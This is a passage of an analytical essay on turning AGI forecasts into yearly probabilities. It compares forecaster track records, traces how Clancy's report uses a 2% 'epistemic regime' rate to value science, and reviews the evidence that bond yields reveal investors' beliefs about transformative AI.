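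Five of the groups give similar probabilities for 2100 or soon after, from 75% to 87%, which imply yearly rates of 1.8% to 2.6%. They disagree about the next few years. For 2030, Samotsvety's rate was about 40 times that of the superforecasters. A funder with benefits due in 70 years would therefore get similar results from any of the five forecasts, but a funder with benefits due in ten years should choose one that states a probability for a date about ten years away, because the results would differ.

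### Track records

If some of these forecasters had proved much more accurate than others, a user could give their rates more weight. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a 2025 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had known answers by then, and gives the forecasts for four AI benchmarks. Three of these were the best scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was a gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

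| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. This is a reason to distrust the low rates from 2022, but it does not show what more accurate rates would be.

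One way to use the scores is to shift trust from one group to the other. A user who trusted both groups equally would start with a 33% chance of AGI by 2050, or 1.4% a year. On average, the experts put 2.5 times as much probability on the actual outcomes as the other group did. If we treat the four results as a single piece of evidence of that strength, the experts' weight rises to 72% and the combined chance to 39%, or 1.8% a year. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and the combined chance would be almost 46%. They are unlikely to be independent, since faster progress in language models would explain them all, so the answer is probably nearer 39%. Shifting trust can't raise the rate above the experts' own 2.2% a year, even though the experts also underestimated the pace of progress.

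The rest of the scoring weakens the case for even this much adjustment. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so a good record so far does little to show whose long-range forecasts to believe.

The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A rule such as "halve every waiting time" would have improved the AI forecasts but made these worse. Shifting all the dates sooner also made the results worse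 when Levermore scored the 2016 ESPAI forecasts for narrow AI tasks.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical member's, which supports using a combined forecast instead of relying on one forecaster. But even the combined forecasts did not beat the extended trend. AGI has no equally simple trend to extend, because nobody knows what level of any measure corresponds to it.

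Correcting the 2026 rates for mistakes made in 2022 would also count the same evidence twice. The LEAP panel answered after the Olympiad result and could take it into account. How far its members did so is unknown, but anyone who raises LEAP's 2.1% because forecasters in 2022 underestimated the pace of progress assumes that the panel made no adjustment for that result.

The absence of AGI so far is also weak evidence against the surveys' rates. At 2.5% a year from 2012, the chance of arrival by 2026 was 29%, and at the 2016 ESPAI rate it was 14%. Both rates remain quite believable if neither survey's milestone has arrived by the end of 2026.

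The AGI forecasts can first be tested directly in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by then, and the AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but otherwise it will favour the superforecasters' only slightly, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

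## A published conversion followed from source to use

The funder who pays for better scientific institutions comes from Clancy's report on the returns to science, which he drafted in 2023 and revised in May 2024. Clancy asks how much good a year of science does, and whether faster science is worth the risk of helping someone engineer a pandemic. He compares the actual world with one where all science stops for a year.

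The two worlds have the same incomes for the first 74 years, because Clancy estimates that discoveries take 20 years to become technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person. Income growth in the world without the year of science then slows from 1% to 0.75% for one year, which leaves everyone there about 0.25% poorer from then on. Health also improves a little more slowly.

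Those losses begin in the 2090s, so they count only if past trends still hold then. Clancy calls the period in which the trends hold the current *epistemic regime*. AI could end the regime by causing explosive growth or by killing everyone, and so could a nuclear war. The regime also ends if the effects of policies simply become too hard to forecast. Clancy assumes a constant yearly chance, p, that the regime continues. Total expected welfare is then

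V = Σ [p^t · n(t)u(t) + (1 − p^t) · n̂(t)û(t)]

Here n(t) is the number of people in year t and u(t) is each person's welfare if the regime has lasted. The terms with hats are the same quantities if it has ended. Clancy assumes that a year without science changes neither the chance that the regime ends nor what happens afterwards. The second half of the sum is therefore the same in both worlds and cancels when he subtracts one from the other, so he doesn't have to estimate how good or bad life after transformative AI would be. In the half that remains, welfare in year t is multiplied by p^t. This works like a discount, although Clancy gives future people the same moral weight as people alive today.

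### From a panel's range to 1.6% a year

The main input comes from an essay contest that Open Philanthropy held on AI. According to the announcement, which Clancy quotes, the panelists' probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Clancy counts 20 years and converts each end of the range:

- p^20 = 1 − 0.10, so p is 0.995 and the yearly chance of AGI is 0.5%.
- p^20 = 1 − 0.45, so p is 0.971 and the yearly chance of AGI is 2.9%.

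Clancy then assumes 1.6% a year, which gives 27.5% by 2043. He doesn't explain the choice, but 27.5% is exactly halfway between 10% and 45%. Averaging the two yearly rates instead would give 1.7% a year, or 29.5% by 2043. His figure therefore matches averaging first and converting afterwards, which is the right order for combining forecasts. It may still differ from the panel's average, which would be well below 27.5% if most of the panelists were close to 10%.

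Clancy also uses the panel's probabilities of AGI as probabilities of transformative AI, which treats the two as the same event. If past trends continued for some years after AGI, the regime would last longer than his rate implies.

In his equations, p is the chance of *staying* in the regime, 0.98 in the final model, but the heading above the conversion describes it as the chance of leaving. A reader who followed the heading and entered 0.02 would discount welfare two years from now to 0.04% of its value.

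### The other ways a regime can end

Clancy adds two smaller risks. For extinction, he uses Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which he reads as giving a 1 in 6 chance by 2100, including 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. Subtracting the AI part to avoid counting it twice leaves 1 in 15, or about 0.08% a year. For a major economic break, he uses the economist Thomas Philippon's finding of one large change in the trend of productivity since the industrial revolution, in the 1930s. Clancy dates the revolution to 1700, so he counts one break in about 300 years, or 0.3% a year. A single event is very little evidence for a rate, and the usual 95% interval for a count of one runs from about 0.01% to 1.7% a year.

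The sum is 1.6% + 0.08% + 0.3% = 1.98%, which Clancy rounds to 2%. Multiplying the three chances of *not* leaving and subtracting the product from 1 gives almost the same answer, 1.97%. AI makes up about four-fifths of the total.

Clancy compares the result with two other estimates. One comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants were not asked about epistemic regimes, so he derives an estimate from two of their forecasts for 2100: extinction from causes other than an engineered pandemic, and growth in world output of more than 15% in at least one year. He assumes that each outcome rules out the other, so he adds their probabilities and converts the sum to an annual probability over 77 years.

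| Group | Extinction | Growth above 15% | Sum | Yearly chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.9% | 2.75% | 3.65% | 0.05% |
| Experts | 5.1% | 25% | 30.1% | 0.46% |

Counting any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, instead of only extinction, raises the yearly figures to 0.15% and 0.7%, so Clancy's full range is 0.05% to 0.7%. He thinks the range is probably too low, because a regime can end in other ways and forecasts that stop at 2100 may not hold for centuries afterwards. At 0.2% a year, near the middle of the range, the world would have an even chance of still looking much as it does today in 350 years.

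Clancy does use the tournament rates elsewhere in the report. The experts gave a 10.25% chance of a major engineered pandemic by 2100, but in many of the futures they imagined, AI or extinction would have come first. Clancy therefore divides by the chance that the regime lasts, which raises the figure to 14.6%. The experts' own rate is right for this step, even though Clancy prefers 2% for valuing science, because the aim is to recover what the experts believed.

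Clancy also compares his idea with the discount rate used by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. According to a report he cites by the research group Rethink Priorities, GiveWell discounts future benefits by 1.4% a year to allow for events such as catastrophe, political instability or major economic change. Clancy considers this close to his own idea but narrower. It covers only events that stop the benefits from arriving, and probably only in the places where GiveWell's charities work.

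### How the rate affects the value of science

In Clancy's models, a value of 100 means that a dollar spent on science does 100 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. With p at 0.98 and no risk of engineered pandemics, his simpler model gives 331. Clancy prefers a second model, which has more realistic assumptions about health and gives 69.

He publishes results only for p = 0.98, but notes that a higher p makes science look better because the regime is more likely to last until the benefits arrive. He calls 0.98 conservative because it gives the distant future less weight than the tournament rates would, which favours pausing science.

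The formula for the simpler model makes it possible to test other values. The gain from higher incomes is roughly proportional to

a^74 · a/(1 − a), where a = p × 1.006

The 1.006 appears because Clancy assumes the population grows by 0.6% a year. The first factor covers the wait until the benefits begin, and the second adds up the years in which people enjoy them. A higher chance of leaving the regime reduces both. The health gains are even more sensitive to this chance because Clancy assumes they keep compounding.

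Using GiveWell's 1.4% instead of 2% would raise the value of science from 331 to about 1,800. If the rate is below about 0.6%, *a* is greater than 1 and the value is infinite, because population growth outpaces the discounting. Most of the tournament range is below that threshold. Clancy's preferred model avoids this problem by holding the number of births constant.

### The same step with forecasts from 2026

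The surveys available in 2026 imply yearly chances of about 2% (the LEAP experts), 3% (the 2023 ESPAI forecast for HLMI) and 9% (the AI safety leaders). The table adds Clancy's 0.38% for other causes to each and applies his simpler model to the total. The last column includes the danger from engineered pandemics, using an extra 0.0385% annual risk of death, which Clancy derives from the tournament's biosecurity experts.

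| Yearly chance from AI | Total chance of leaving | Expected years left | Chance the regime lasts 74 years | Value of science, no pandemic risk | Value with the experts' pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (Clancy) | 2% | 50 | 22% | 331 | 239 |
| 2% | 2.38% | 42 | 17% | 154 | 96 |
| 3% | 3.38% | 30 | 8% | 31 | 6 |
| 9% | 9.38% | 11 | 0.07% | 0.04 | −2.5 |

From the top row to the bottom, the expected number of years left falls by a factor of less than five, but the value of science without pandemic risk falls by a factor of more than 7,000. This is because at 9.38% a year, almost none of the value is left after 74 years. Even raising the rate from 2% to 2.38% halves the value. Without pandemic risk, a dollar spent on science does less good than a dollar given to the person on $50,000 once the total rate passes about 6.3%.

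The preferred model is less sensitive at first, but not at 9%. If its population is roughly constant, the part of the value that comes from higher incomes falls from 39 to about 24, then 8, then 0.02.

With the experts' pandemic risk, the highest rate also makes the net value of science negative. Clancy assumes that dangerous new biotechnology arrives in about 15 years and that a year of science brings it one year closer. At 9.38% a year, there is a 23% chance that the regime is still in place when this harm begins, but almost no chance that it lasts until the benefits arrive. A funder with very short timelines would therefore conclude that general science does more harm than good, unless some of its benefits arrive much sooner than Clancy assumes.

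A higher rate also strengthens the case for pausing science to avoid extinction. In an extension of the model, Clancy allows an engineered pandemic to kill everyone, which would destroy whatever value lies beyond the current regime. Using the biosecurity experts' forecasts, he finds that pausing science is better if that later value exceeds 472 years of the world's present welfare. With a 3.38% chance of leaving the regime, the threshold drops to about 11 years. The benefits of science shrink as the regime becomes less likely to last, while the loss from extinction stays almost the same.

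Clancy's main conclusion was that the benefits of science outweigh the pandemic deaths forecasters expect, and the main reason for doubt was the risk of extinction. The conclusion still holds at 2.38%, though by a smaller margin. At 3.38% it is fragile under the biosecurity experts' estimates, but Clancy gives reasons to trust the superforecasters' much lower estimates, under which the value is still about 30.

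### If the rate changes over time

Clancy says he has no confidence that p is the same every year. This is one of his reasons for preferring the second model, in which the effects of science fade and the distant future matters less.

If the rate changes over time, p^t is replaced with the survival probability S(t) from a curve the forecast supports. Suppose the annual chance of leaving the regime is 9.38% for ten years and then falls to 2.38% if transformative AI has still not arrived. The chance that the regime lasts 74 years rises from 0.07% to 8%, and the value of science without pandemic risk rises from 0.04 to 73. The expected time left in the regime doubles to 22 years. Anyone with short timelines who is considering a slow project should therefore put more effort into estimating the rate after 2036 than into refining the rate before it.

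The panel's range raises the same problem. Averaging the survival curves for 0.5% and 2.9% gives a 39% chance of no AGI after 74 years, while Clancy's constant 1.6% gives 30%. In the simpler model, averaging the values of science at the two rates gives about 14,000 instead of 331. Nearly all of the higher figure comes from combining the low rate with a population that grows forever, so it supports using Clancy's second model more than it supports spending more on science.

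### Working backwards from interest rates

Clancy also checks his assumption about American growth against a forecast from financial markets. The yields on long-term inflation-adjusted bonds imply growth of about 2% a year per person. In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tried to infer investors' beliefs about AI from the market's discount, using the same kind of bond, whereas Clancy derives a discount from a belief about AI.

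Their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), explains the mechanism with a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here g is the growth of consumption, ρ measures how much people prefer having things now, and σ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later, or to be dead, so borrowers must offer them more interest. The risk of extinction enters the formula as a higher ρ. Good and bad outcomes from AI should therefore both raise interest rates. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

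In this model, a yearly chance of extinction raises the real interest rate by almost exactly the same number of percentage points. If investors expected a constant 9% chance each year that AI would kill everyone, the real rate would be about 11%. The American ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Rates over 30 to 50 years were also low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating its likelihood.

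The method can rule out extreme beliefs more easily than it can measure moderate ones. Using data from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that when forecasters raised their expectation of long-run growth by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, which also depend on other factors, such as ageing populations. The effect of a belief in a 1% or 2% yearly chance of transformative AI could easily be too small to distinguish from the effects of those other factors.

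The main objection is that growth might not make people want to save less. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy far more satisfaction after AGI, people should save more now, and falling interest rates could signal that AGI is coming. Chow and colleagues partly agree, writing that if new goods keep extra spending as valuable as ever, the prospect of beneficial AI would leave real rates unchanged, though the prospect of extinction would still raise them.

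Later evidence has made the direction harder to defend. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; updated July 2026) examines American government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. After correction for the number of bonds tested, the result for all 30 dates together is statistically significant over 15 trading days on either side of the release, but not over 30 trading days.

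In a simple version of the standard model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. The second reading is hard to believe on its own, because the declines would add up to 2.9 points over 30 releases. Investors would have had to start with a yearly chance at least that high, unless it rose again between releases. Andrews and Farboodi also have direct evidence against it. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day would both be worthless after an extreme outcome, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices, but the ratio did change for long maturities.

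Yields could also fall while investors expect more growth. AI's gains may go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields have to be bad news about growth. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise their explanation, good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and makes its debt safer. The change in yields may also depend on the kind of model released. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fall around releases of models that companies keep to themselves but rise around releases of models that anyone can download.

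Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors probably take transformative AI seriously, but cannot tell which explanation is right. Under some of these explanations, a fall in yields means that investors expect less from AI, and under others that they expect more. A funder therefore could not tell from the bond market whether to raise or lower Clancy's yearly rate of 1.6%.
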